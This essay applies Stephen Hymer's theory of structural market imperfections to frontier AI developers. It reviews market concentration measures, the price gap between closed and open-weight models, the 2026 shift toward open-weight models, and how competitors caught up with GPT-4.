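# Hymer's Theory of Structural Market Imperfections and the Dominance of Frontier AI Developers

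## Hymer's theory of why some firms stay dominant

Stephen Hymer (1934–1974) was a Canadian economist who helped found the theory of the multinational firm. In his 1960 doctoral thesis, he argued that some companies expand and stay ahead because they have advantages that competitors cannot buy or copy on equal terms. Such advantages can exist only where competition is imperfect. In the textbook model of perfect competition, many small firms use the same technology and none can influence the price. A structural market imperfection is a lasting departure from this model that results from how an industry is organized, for example from exclusive technology.

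The theory matters today because only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. If Hymer was right about dominance in general, these companies might stay dominant through advantages of this kind alone, without agreeing to keep others out or to limit competition with each other. No published work appears to apply Hymer by name to AI developers. The economists who discuss him write about cigarettes, aircraft and personal computers, so applying his theory to AI has to start from his arguments and his critics' responses.

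### The puzzle of the foreign owner

Hymer (1960), in *The international operations of national firms, a study of direct foreign investment*, examined why companies own and run businesses in foreign countries, which the economics of his day explained badly. Economists treated this as a flow of capital, which should move from countries with low returns to countries with high ones until the returns evened out. Casson (2014), in *Coase and international business*, reports that capital instead tended to flow from high-profit countries to low-profit ones, that it flowed in both directions at once, and that the balance between the two directions differed by industry.

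A gap in returns also could not explain why the investor wanted control, since somebody who only wants a foreign return can buy foreign bonds. Running a business abroad is harder. The newcomer knows the language, law and customers less well than a local firm does, and it bears political risks. If every firm had the same technology and paid the same for its inputs, the local firm should win. Yet foreign owners were doing well, and Hymer wanted to know what advantage made up for this handicap.

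Hymer gave two main reasons why a firm may want to control a foreign business. The first is to exploit a monopolistic advantage, something the firm has and its rivals cannot get on equal terms. In a passage that Casson quotes, Hymer wrote that a firm may want control "in order to appropriate fully the returns on certain skills and abilities". The second reason is to end competition between the firm and the foreign business, which Hymer called the removal of conflict. He considered spreading risk across countries a minor motive because, as Dunning and Pitelis (2009) explain in *The Political Economy of Globalization*, an investor can spread risk without controlling anything.

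Hymer illustrated the removal of conflict with a trade war over cigarettes, which Dunning and Pitelis reproduce. A high tariff limited what the American Tobacco Company could export to Britain. In September 1901 it bought a young British firm, Ogden's, and began a publicity campaign for cheap cigarettes, while its chairman threatened to spend up to £6 million to win a large share of the British and continental trade. Within a month, thirteen leading British producers merged into the Imperial Tobacco Company, with an issued capital of £14.5 million. After several months of cut-throat competition, the two sides divided the world market in September 1902. Imperial took over Ogden's and kept Britain and Ireland, American Tobacco kept the United States and its dependencies, and a new company, British-American Tobacco, handled the rest of the export business.

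The two sides stopped competing because each had enough money to hurt the other, neither could drive the other out, and both stood to gain by stopping, not because either had a better cigarette or a cheaper machine. They did so through explicit collusion, an agreement between rivals to soften competition. Ownership can also soften competition. Hymer (1971), in *L'entreprise multinationale et la division internationale du travail*, wrote that American companies, which could not legally form cartels, invested in their foreign customers, suppliers or competitors instead. He also thought the largest firms might stop fighting each other without any agreement, because once each of them sold in every region, faster growth in one region would no longer upset the balance between them. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which rivals hold back because each anticipates what the others will do.

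Each half of the theory can hold without the other. Two cement makers with identical plants, costs and products have no advantage over each other, but both would earn more if they merged or split the market, provided that outsiders could not easily enter. A firm with a secret process can earn more than its competitors for as long as the process stays secret, even if they all refuse to cooperate with it.

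Some economists stress how closely monopolistic advantages and the removal of conflict are linked in practice. Ietto-Gillies (2019), in *Transnational corporations, nation-states and labour*, points out that a firm's advantages are part of the same imperfect market that produces the conflicts, and that they give the firm the means to buy its rivals. Casson adds that an advantage may itself be the source of the monopoly power that firms then protect by colluding. Both points are fair descriptions of how big firms behave, but we can still ask what the advantage would achieve by itself. For AI developers, the question is whether the leaders would stay ahead without collusion. This question keeps Hymer's monopolistic advantages and treats the removal of conflict as a competing explanation for why the same few firms lead.

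### Five sources of advantage

Hymer did not define precisely what counts as an advantage. Later writers listed five: exclusive and permanent control of proprietary technology, privileged access to inputs, economies of scale, control of distribution, and differentiated products. The list fits the view that Hymer was concerned with structural imperfections, a reading of the thesis that Dunning and Rugman (1985) helped to establish in *The Influence of Hymer's Dissertation on the Theory of Foreign Direct Investment*. The word "permanent" is probably too strong. In the passages that Casson quotes, Hymer wrote of skills, abilities and unequal firms, and he set no condition about time. Hardly any technology stays exclusive forever, so a theory that required permanent control would explain almost nothing. Hymer's argument needs the advantage to last only as long as the firm exploits it.

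The ideas behind the list came from industrial economics, above all from Bain's *Barriers to new competition* (1956). A barrier to entry is a condition that lets established firms earn more than the normal return without attracting new competitors. Bain gave a chapter each to economies of large scale and product differentiation. Disner, writing on antitrust law, names absolute cost advantages as the third classic barrier. A firm has an absolute cost advantage when its costs are lower than its rivals' at any level of output, so exclusive technology and privileged access to inputs belong in this category. Control of distribution fits best with product differentiation, since both concern how a firm reaches its customers.

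Exclusive technology is the simplest of the five. Xerox introduced its plain-paper copier in 1959 and, largely because of its patents, faced almost no competition in plain-paper copying through the 1960s. Other companies could take the machine apart, but they could not lawfully build it. Where patents are weak, a firm relies on secrecy instead, and its advantage lasts only until a competitor works out the method or hires someone who knows it.

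Privileged access to inputs means getting a material or a site on terms that others cannot get. An aluminium smelter with a long contract for cheap hydroelectric power can undersell an identical smelter that pays the market price for electricity. Hymer noticed that firms sought such access out of fear as well as ambition. Some American manufacturers bought foreign producers of raw materials because they worried somebody else would corner the supply.

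A firm has economies of scale when its average cost per unit falls as it makes more units. A car maker has to design a model and buy the presses and dies before it sells a single car, and that expense comes to a tenth as much per car if it makes 300,000 cars instead of 30,000. Economies of scale keep newcomers out when the plant size with the lowest average cost is large compared with the whole market. A newcomer must then either start small, with high costs, or start big and push the price down for every firm, including itself.

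Hymer (1971), in *De quelques contradictions relatives à la firme plurinationale et l'efficacité*, reported from studies of productivity and firm size that productivity rises with size up to some minimum, beyond which the two are only weakly related. Most parent companies were already past that point. But he suspected that the comparison understated what large firms contribute, because they take on work that nobody would attempt if only small firms existed, and comparing output per worker does not measure this.

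A firm that controls distribution has an advantage in reaching buyers. For much of the twentieth century, the big British brewers owned many of the country's pubs and sold mainly their own beer in them, so a rival with a better beer might still struggle to find bars that would serve it. Hymer counted control over marketing channels among the main aims of investment abroad. He thought that if countries kept those channels under local control, more independent centres of innovation would appear and buyers would probably have more choice.

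When products are differentiated, buyers do not see competing goods as interchangeable. This can be because of real quality, habit or advertising. Coca-Cola, for example, outsells cheaper colas. Pitelis (2006), in *Stephen Herbert Hymer and/on the (theory of the) MNE and international business*, mentions Coca-Cola's secret recipe and Benetton's colours as assets that can let a company keep control even when it pays other firms to do the manufacturing.

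Some of these barriers are inherent to the industry, and established firms build others deliberately, a distinction Disner also draws. A firm can do this without colluding, as when a brewer buys up pubs to the disadvantage of other brewers.

### Why not sell the know-how?

An advantage alone does not explain why a firm owns foreign operations, because the firm could license the advantage to a local firm that knows the country better. Hymer argued that firms often decline to do so because of market structure. If there are only one or a few possible licensees, each has monopoly power in its own market, and the licensor and licensee earn less in total as two separate monopolists than they would as one firm.

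An owner can earn less by licensing a process than by using it. Suppose the process makes a product at no cost per unit, and buyers take 12 − p units at a price of p. An owner who runs the factory does best at a price of 6, selling 6 units and earning 36. Suppose the owner instead licenses a local monopolist for a fee on each unit. The owner's most profitable fee is 6. The licensee adds its own margin to that fee, charges 9 and sells only 3 units. The owner collects 18 and the licensee 9, for a total of 27, and customers pay 50% more per unit. A lump-sum fee would avoid the loss, but the two sides would have to agree on what the licence is worth, and Pitelis notes that Hymer had already seen how they might differ about this, honestly or dishonestly. With several licensees, the owner must also stop them from competing the profit away, and antitrust law may forbid doing so by contract.

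Hymer added that both problems disappear if there are many buyers. Casson says this is a mistake, because even then the owner would gain by choosing a few licensees and giving each an exclusive territory, and might need ownership to police the borders between them.

Critics thought Hymer had left out a more important imperfection, the transaction costs of trading knowledge. Peter Buckley and Mark Casson set out the argument in 1976. A buyer cannot judge know-how without seeing it, and after seeing it may no longer need to pay for it. A licensee can copy the technology or quietly improve on it. The firm therefore keeps the knowledge in-house and uses it in its own plants. In 1985 Dunning and Rugman directly criticized Hymer for focusing on structural imperfections and neglecting these costs.

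This criticism of the thesis was largely right, as Pitelis, who admires Hymer, concedes. Hymer wrote in the thesis that "The firm internalizes or supersedes the market", but he included little analysis of transaction costs. In 1968, however, he published an article in French that applied Ronald Coase's theory of the firm to international business. Coase had argued in 1937 that firms exist because using the market has a cost. The anthology *Multinational Corporations* carries Hymer's article under the English title "The Large Multinational 'Corporation'". According to Pitelis, Hymer discussed dishonest licensees and specialised assets, and pointed out that knowledge travels faster inside a firm than between firms. Yamin reports that the article came to light only in 1990, five years after the criticism, and that scholars have since generally accepted Hymer as the pioneer of the economic theory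 of the multinational.

The reply helps Hymer's reputation more than it supports his account of dominance. Difficulty in selling know-how gives a firm good reason to keep it in-house, but it doesn't explain why another firm couldn't develop the same know-how itself. Explaining that still requires a structural barrier, such as a patent or research costs that few firms can afford.

Later theorists disagreed about whether a firm must own some special advantage before it can become multinational. John Dunning held that it must. His opponents answered that some firms go abroad merely to control quality or save tax. Dunning replied that the ability to do this inside the firm was also an advantage, which, as Casson recounts, exposed him to the charge of tautology. If whatever a successful firm does well counts as its advantage, no evidence could disprove the theory. Anyone applying it therefore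 has to identify the advantage from evidence other than the success it is supposed to explain.

### Is the advantage just efficiency?

Other economists accepted that leading firms have special advantages but disputed what follows from this. Teece (2006), in *Reflections on the Hymer thesis and the multinational enterprise*, argues that Hymer was right that multinationals could not exist under perfect competition but wrong to infer that harmful market power must come with them. Edith Penrose had taken a similar position in her 1959 book on the growth of firms. As Pitelis presents her view, a firm's advantages are efficiency advantages at first, because they grow out of knowledge and innovation inside the firm. The firm may later defend them with monopolistic practices, and the result can then be wasteful even though the process that led to it was not. In 1973, Harold Demsetz argued more generally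 that an industry may have few firms and high profits because the best firms grew large, so concentration and profit alone do not show whether firms dominate through market power or merit.

This objection is strong, and Hymer did not really answer it in the thesis. He came closer in a 1970 article in the *American Economic Review*, where he wrote that "bigness is in part paid by fewness and a decline in competition". In the French text of 1971, which covers much of the same ground, he grants that the American record makes it hard to accuse large firms of innovating too little, but he objects to the direction their innovation takes. Large firms tend to imitate one another, and since buyers can choose only from what is on offer, the firms' forecasts of demand tend to come true. He thought consumers would be offered the full range of possibilities only if there were many independent centres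 of decision. Dunning and Pitelis find this contestable, because somebody would have to say what people need before judging that innovation has taken the wrong direction. They have a point, but Hymer's reply at least separates the question of whether a leader is efficient from the question of whether it would be better to have more leaders, which people often confuse.

The related criticism that Hymer's analysis was static is harder to answer. He described how a firm uses an advantage but said little about where it came from or how it might erode. Raymond Vernon, at Harvard in the 1960s, focused on that erosion. In his product cycle, which Ietto-Gillies summarises, the first firm to develop a product has a monopoly until other firms imitate it, first at home and then abroad, and the original producer eventually has to compete on cost.

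Vernon's view has held up better than Hymer's on this point. Hymer expected a few giant firms to end up colluding to share world markets. Dunning and Pitelis grant that Boeing and Airbus look something like this, but they find competition growing in many other industries. The leading firms often helped create that competition. American companies outsourced work to India, which helped build the Indian firms that now compete with them, and the Chinese company Lenovo became one of the world's leading computer makers by buying IBM's personal computer business. Hymer's theory explains why a firm is ahead at a given time better than it predicts which firms will be ahead later.

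### Applying the theory to AI developers

The same terms can describe much of the AI industry. A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the most capable at a given time. Its main product is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The model's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called parameters. The developer sets these by training the model on enormous quantities of text, using many thousands of specialised chips, and then refining it with examples, human judgements and tasks that a computer can mark. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Serving the model, or running it for users, takes further computation for every answer, so the cost of serving rises with use, while the cost of training does not. Developers sell subscriptions to chatbots, and they sell other businesses metered access through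 an interface that software can call. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters to itself, whereas anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on suitable machines.

Each of Hymer's advantages has an obvious counterpart in frontier AI. Developers keep some training methods secret, and economists of AI distinguish this private know-how from general algorithmic progress, which lets everybody reach a given capability with less training compute. The inputs are chips, electricity and data. Training a model costs the same whether it serves a thousand customers or a hundred million, which favours scale. Phones, office software and messaging apps are distribution channels, and users have habits and preferences among chatbots. Competitors also have obvious ways round these barriers. Researchers publish their work and change employers, and a competitor can use distillation,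 training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Success abroad is weaker evidence of a firm's advantage in a single worldwide industry than in the case of foreign factories, which Hymer's theory addressed. A foreign firm that beats local firms in their home market must have an advantage at least large enough to cover the costs of being foreign, so its success is some evidence of such an advantage. But a developer in San Francisco serves customers in Lyon and Lagos over the same network as customers at home. It faces few costs of being foreign, so its success abroad proves much less.

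Economists disagree about how much the international setting matters to Hymer's theory. Casson quotes John McManus, who built on Hymer in the early 1970s, as saying that the word "international" plays no substantive role in the analysis. It would apply equally well to a firm with plants in several American states. Ietto-Gillies disagrees, arguing that operating under several governments lets a company exploit differences in tax, currency and labour rules, which a firm in one country cannot do. McManus's view seems good enough for explaining why a few AI developers lead, although governments still decide which chips and models may cross their borders.

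### Four tests

Claims about an AI company's advantage need direct evidence, because there is no handicap to reason from and Dunning's tautology is a reason for caution. Peteraf, a scholar of business strategy, identified the general conditions for a lasting competitive advantage. Firms must differ in their resources, the better resources must not move easily to other firms, and competition must be limited both before and after a firm acquires its position. Combined with Hymer's distinction between advantage and collusion, these conditions yield four tests.

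The advantage must be exclusive, meaning that others cannot buy, copy or build its equal on similar terms. A group of firms can share an exclusive advantage. If three companies have enough chips to train a frontier model and a fourth cannot get them, access to chips explains why the group is small but not which of the three is ahead.

The advantage must also last long enough for the firm to recover what it spent, and how long that takes varies by industry. A twenty-year patent is of little use if customers move on after two years, whereas a lead of a few months can be very valuable to a company that earns back its investment in that time.

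The advantage must also bring returns above its full cost. If several companies bid for the same scarce input, its price may rise until the seller captures the whole benefit, leaving the winner with large revenue but only an ordinary profit. Peteraf therefore argues that competition for the input must be limited beforehand. The full cost also includes research. Buckley and Casson saw monopoly profit as an important way for an innovating firm to pay for its research, so a wide margin over the cost of serving a model may only recover the cost of training it.

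Finally, the advantage must work without agreement between firms. The test is whether the leader would still lead if every rival acted strictly for itself, with no pact, common owner or habit of holding back. Explicit collusion leaves contracts and letters, but tacit collusion may leave only similar behaviour, which firms facing the same costs would show anyway. High prices are not conclusive either, since a firm with something exclusive to sell can charge them without colluding. Passing all four tests would not show that a company had done any harm, since it might have earned its position by making the best model, as Teece would argue.

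## Model use on OpenRouter and in companies: how concentrated the market is

Whether a few companies dominate AI depends on the measure. Dozens of developers release capable models, and in July 2026 none accounted for as much as a fifth of the text processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace that publishes its usage figures. A year earlier, four American companies took nearly all the revenue on the same marketplace. Hymer's theory concerns firms that earn more from an advantage than their rivals can, so revenue and profit are the most relevant measures, but they are also the hardest to observe.

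### Counts of models, tokens and revenue

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. If four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Four equal firms would give 2,500, and a monopolist 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which is about 3.3 firms in this example. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

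Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each stage of the AI supply chain. For frontier models released in 2025, the index by developer was about 490, equivalent to about twenty developers with equal shares. When models are counted by country, the index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July. The 2025 count is larger, with Chinese organisations releasing 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,000.

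We cannot learn anything about sales from a count of models, because it gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as one with a hundred million users. The count by country matters to governments, but it is a poor measure of any company's power over prices, because companies in the same country still compete with each other.

Usage data are better in this respect. OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models through one interface and charges a small fee on top of each model's price. It measures use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which are on average a little shorter than a word. On 20 July 2026 the largest supplier had 19% of the tokens and every other supplier had less than 16%. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of 1,149 from the suppliers' shares, about what nine firms of equal size would produce. Chinese open-weight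 models had about 66% of the tokens and American developers 33%.

But OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that it handles just under 1% of the business of running models for paying customers. Its figures leave out chatbot subscriptions, companies' direct contracts with developers, and models that companies run on their own machines. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that its customers are mostly young firms building apps and that programming accounts for nearly half of the tokens.

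The same economists found far more concentration within single uses than across the platform. In 2025 the index was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 for translation. A buyer who needs a model for programming cannot do much with one that is good only at translation, so the platform-wide figure probably overstates the choice that buyer has. The economists do not claim, however, that each use is a separate market.

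Nagle and Yue calculated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by its price. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, Google's $831,000, OpenAI's $359,000 and xAI's $348,000. DeepSeek, the leading developer of open-weight models by revenue, had $76,000. These revenues give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,300, equivalent to slightly more than two equal-sized firms sharing the revenue.

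| What is counted | Period | HHI | Equal-sized equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Frontier models, by country | January to July 2026 | about 5,539 | 1.8 |
| OpenRouter tokens, by developer | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| OpenRouter revenue, by developer | one week, September 2025 | about 4,300 | 2.3 |

Part of the gap between the last two rows arose because use of Chinese models grew a great deal in the ten months between them. The rest comes from price, because expensive models earn more per token. Akimitsu concludes that AI models are the least concentrated stage of the supply chain, far less concentrated than chips. That conclusion is based on counts and tokens, and it might not hold if concentration were measured by developers' revenue.

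New developers keep entering the market. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of firms offering the best model available at some price rose from two to eight in about three years, and a model typically held that position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic because entry is so expensive. Demirer and colleagues found that nearly all newcomers on OpenRouter in 2025 offered open-weight models, while the number of developers with closed models stayed at ten from April to December.

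### Sales and profit

Anthropic has the largest known AI revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year if sales continued at their latest rate. The analysis describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate of $12 billion for OpenAI in July 2025, which is too old to compare with Anthropic's figure. Google's AI revenue is harder to isolate because Google also builds its models into search, office software and cloud services.

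In an interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Anthropic's latest annual rate of sales equals 59% of that total, but this is not its market share. Spending was growing fast, so the latest rate exceeds what Anthropic earned over the previous twelve months. Azhar's total also includes purchases from companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool and buys models from developers. Even so, Anthropic clearly receives a large part of the money.

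A developer can charge customers well above the cost of serving them and still lose money overall. Suppose it sells $10 billion of model access and spends $3 billion on running the models and $9 billion on research and training. It keeps 70% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, but loses $2 billion once research and training are included.

Prices suggest that developers of closed models charge well above their serving costs. In 2025 sixteen companies offered DeepSeek's open-weight model V3 on OpenRouter, and such competition should push the price towards the cost of running the model. In the summer of 2025, Nagle and Yue found an average price, weighted by use, of $0.23 per million tokens for open-weight models and $1.86 for closed ones. If closed models cost no more to run than open-weight ones, their developers would have kept about 88% of the price. The true margin was probably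 smaller, because the leading closed models may well be larger and so cost more to run.

The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026. Data centres last for years and do much besides running language models, so these sums are not the cost of one year's AI sales. But compared with $110 billion of customer spending, they make it hard to argue that the industry as a whole already earns more than its full cost, although one leader could still be doing so. On present evidence, the leading developers charge customers more than it costs to serve them, but nobody can say with confidence that their returns exceed their full cost.

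### Why buyers paid more for closed models

The high price of closed models is puzzling because cheaper models were often nearly as good. Nagle and Yue studied this using daily OpenRouter data from May to September 2025 and test scores from two evaluation services. Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue, and their average price was six times that of open-weight models. Yet on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the open-weight models in use scored on average about 90% as high as the closed ones.

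The two economists then looked for closed models that an open-weight model beat on both price and test scores. One was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which cost $2.00 per million input tokens. A Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba cost $0.18 and scored higher on science questions (75% against 67%) and programming problems (52% against 46%), but GPT-4.1 was still used far more. Across all models, open-weight models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores, although the estimates were less certain in some versions of the calculation.

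To put a value on this, Nagle and Yue simulated moving all of a closed model's use to an open-weight model whenever a better and cheaper one existed. In the simulation, average prices fell by about 70% and test scores rose by 14%. If the same price drop applied to the whole market, which they estimate at $35.1 billion in 2025, buyers would have saved $24.8 billion.

That total deserves some caution because it assumes that customers everywhere behave like those on OpenRouter, and that a test score measures what a buyer wants. It also compares prices per token rather than per finished job, and a model at half the price saves nothing if it needs twice as many tokens. Nagle and Yue themselves list sensible reasons a buyer might have for staying with a closed model, such as safety, legal accountability or the cost of rewriting instructions tuned to one model. They also list reasons that look more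 like mistakes, such as the belief that a Chinese model running on an American server sends data to China.

They also note that some of the savings customers passed up were available from newer, cheaper closed models. A customer who overlooks those models has probably not checked prices recently, and is not showing a preference for closed models.

Demirer and colleagues confirmed the price gap with a different method. Comparing 152 models, they found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same score on a combined index of tests. They also found that developers of closed models rarely change a price after launch. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weeks for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight models. Developers of closed models compete by releasing better models at about the old price. The price of the cheapest model that matches GPT-4, OpenAI's leading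 model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. The OECD's price index, which covers models of all qualities, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

A new model can draw use from its developer's older models or add new use, rather than take it from competitors. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of leading models from OpenAI and Google hardly fell. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that Anthropic's customers saw its models as different in kind from the others, in ways that tests did not capture. The launch of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, seemed mainly to bring in additional use. The economists had no control group and could only compare use before and after each launch, so they cannot rule out other causes.

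Buyers can also spread their work over several models, which economists call multihoming. In records from Microsoft's cloud service, the share of firms doing so rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. One model still accounted for more than 90% of use at most of these firms, so they seem to have been trying out the others. Microsoft offered mainly OpenAI's models at the time, and firms that used two models often used two from the same developer.

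Among companies hosting the same open-weight model, a host that cut its price by 1% gained only about 1.1% more use, and some of that came from OpenRouter's software, which automatically favours cheaper hosts. If buyers looked only at price, nearly all of them would go to the cheapest host. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, which partly explains why buyers stay with more expensive ones, but model quality can't explain it because the model is identical.

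### The shift to open-weight models in 2026

According to the investor Tunguz, open-weight models produced 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in a mid-2026 snapshot, compared with about 20% in Nagle and Yue's data from the previous summer. The shift to open-weight models goes beyond OpenRouter. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI had handled through its own API at the end of March. OpenRouter, by comparison, processed little more than 100 trillion tokens in all of 2025.

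Open-weight models have a smaller share of revenue than of tokens because they are cheaper. If closed models cost six times as much, open-weight models with 20% of the tokens would have 20 / (20 + 80 × 6) = 4% of the revenue, which is almost exactly what Nagle and Yue found. With 69% of the tokens and the same price gap, they would have 27% of the revenue.

But the price gap has narrowed among the top models. In October, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, promising the weights by early November. At launch it cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53.

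So Moonshot, which has one of the best open-weight models, no longer sells it for a tenth of the price of a closed one. Perhaps a model this capable costs more to run, or perhaps Moonshot can charge more because there are few alternatives of the same quality. In the second case, Moonshot would have a small monopolistic advantage of its own, but a fragile one, because other hosts can offer the same model for less once the weights are public.

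### Chinese models in American companies

Market statistics miss some of the use of open-weight models. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. They attributed this adoption to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. They also found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want.

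The House committee chairs examined three companies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, according to Bot Mutiny's *House Committees Say Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor Maker Anysphere Use Chinese Open-Weight* (2026). One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The models run on American infrastructure, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba therefore earned nothing directly from Airbnb's use, although its model may have replaced one that Airbnb would otherwise have paid for. Measures based on developers' revenue do not capture this kind of competition.

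The chairs picked the three companies as illustrations, so these examples don't show how common the practice is. The chairs were also arguing a position, since they regard the trend as a threat to national security. Their account of why companies choose these models is still believable, because it draws on documents and briefings from the companies and is consistent with the prices.

The chairs' warning about the cost of removing Chinese models later is less convincing. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they compare the models with equipment from the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, and expect that removing them would take years and cost taxpayers billions. Replacing a language model can be tedious and expensive, because a company has to adapt and test the new one, but it doesn't require replacing hardware on thousands of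 masts, as removing network equipment does.

### Quality or habit

The premium for closed models could reflect real differences in quality or the inertia of buyers who know a brand and don't want the trouble of switching. Both would count as product differentiation in Hymer's list, but a leader that relies on quality has to keep producing better models to stay ahead, while inertia would let it keep its customers for a while even after its models fell behind.

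Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* to show how even careful buyers could end up staying with one developer. A company that builds an application on one developer's AI model learns how to adapt that model, which makes further work with it cheaper. If this experience is useful only with that model, the company may stay even when a competitor later offers one that would otherwise suit it better. A far-sighted developer may therefore charge little at first and earn its money once customers have learned enough to stay, so low profits today would be compatible with market power later. This strategy becomes harder if experience carries over between models, and Xu and colleagues do not measure how far it does. Cursor, which they give as an example, already combines models from several developers.

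Buyers have switched models quickly when they saw a reason to. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point. The ten leading models in December, which had about 60% of the tokens, did not exist in February. Open-weight models rose from a fifth of the tokens to more than two thirds in about a year. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and some of the shift must have come from new customers without established habits, so large companies with long contracts may well move more slowly. But if a brand could keep customers despite a clearly better offer elsewhere, there should be some sign of it in these figures, and it is hard to find any.

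Quality that tests don't measure seems to explain more of the premium, at least for difficult work. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They credit Anthropic's better tools, such as its programming assistant Claude Code, and point out that developers can train a model to do well on public tests. They are heavy users and had just tested the alternative, so they are unlikely to have chosen Fable out of ignorance. Habit probably matters more in routine work, where buyers have less reason to compare models and many cheap ones would be good enough.

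## GPT-4's lead and the firms that caught up

For most of 2023, no competitor could match OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI kept the methods behind it secret. This exclusive technology was not enough to keep OpenAI at the top for long. Google matched GPT-4 within nine months of its release in March 2023, and within eighteen months companies in several countries had surpassed the original version.

### The argument for concentration

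In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) called OpenAI the clear market leader and argued that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply it more cheaply than several. Training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million by one estimate, while a conversation with ChatGPT cost OpenAI a few cents. Two companies that train equivalent models therefore spend about twice as much on training as one would. A single model can also plan holidays and check computer code, so a developer can spread the cost of training over many kinds of customer.

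Vipra and Korinek added that the first firms had already secured scarce chips, data and engineers, and that trade secrets were a growing barrier. OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size and design, citing competition and safety. Google did the same with PaLM 2 and began to hold back research papers until it had turned the results into products. Vipra and Korinek expected a few firms at the frontier and intense competition behind it. They based this prediction on the structure of the industry, as they knew of no collusion between developers.

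The forecast soon became outdated. In a version for an April 2024 conference, also titled *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) still saw two leaders well ahead of the rest. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 90.1 and Google's Gemini Ultra 90.0, while the next model, from the French company Mistral, scored 81.2. They doubted whether the models Meta, Amazon and xAI were preparing could compete.

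Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported in *Concentrating Intelligence* that by September 2024, 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Each model gets a rating from these votes, like a chess player's. A model rated Δ points above another should win a comparison with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). OpenAI's best model had 1,316 points and Meta's Llama 3.1, in fifth place, had 1,266, so OpenAI's model would beat Meta's only about 57% of the time. It would beat the original GPT-4, which had 1,186 points, about 68% of the time.

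Korinek and Vipra now described competition as fierce, but still argued that costs could concentrate the market in the future. Spending on training compute was roughly tripling every year, so a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer developers. The market was growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not say whether it would grow faster than spending. They feared that AI developers might follow digital platforms, where years of loss-making competition ended with a few survivors. They also saw a new danger, that a company with better models could use them to speed up its own research and pull further ahead.

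The revision was sensible, but it exposes a weakness in the original argument. Economies of scale were just as large in 2024 as in 2023, so they cannot explain both why OpenAI was alone in the lead and why other firms caught up. By 2024, many more firms were willing to pay for training and had learned to spend the money well.

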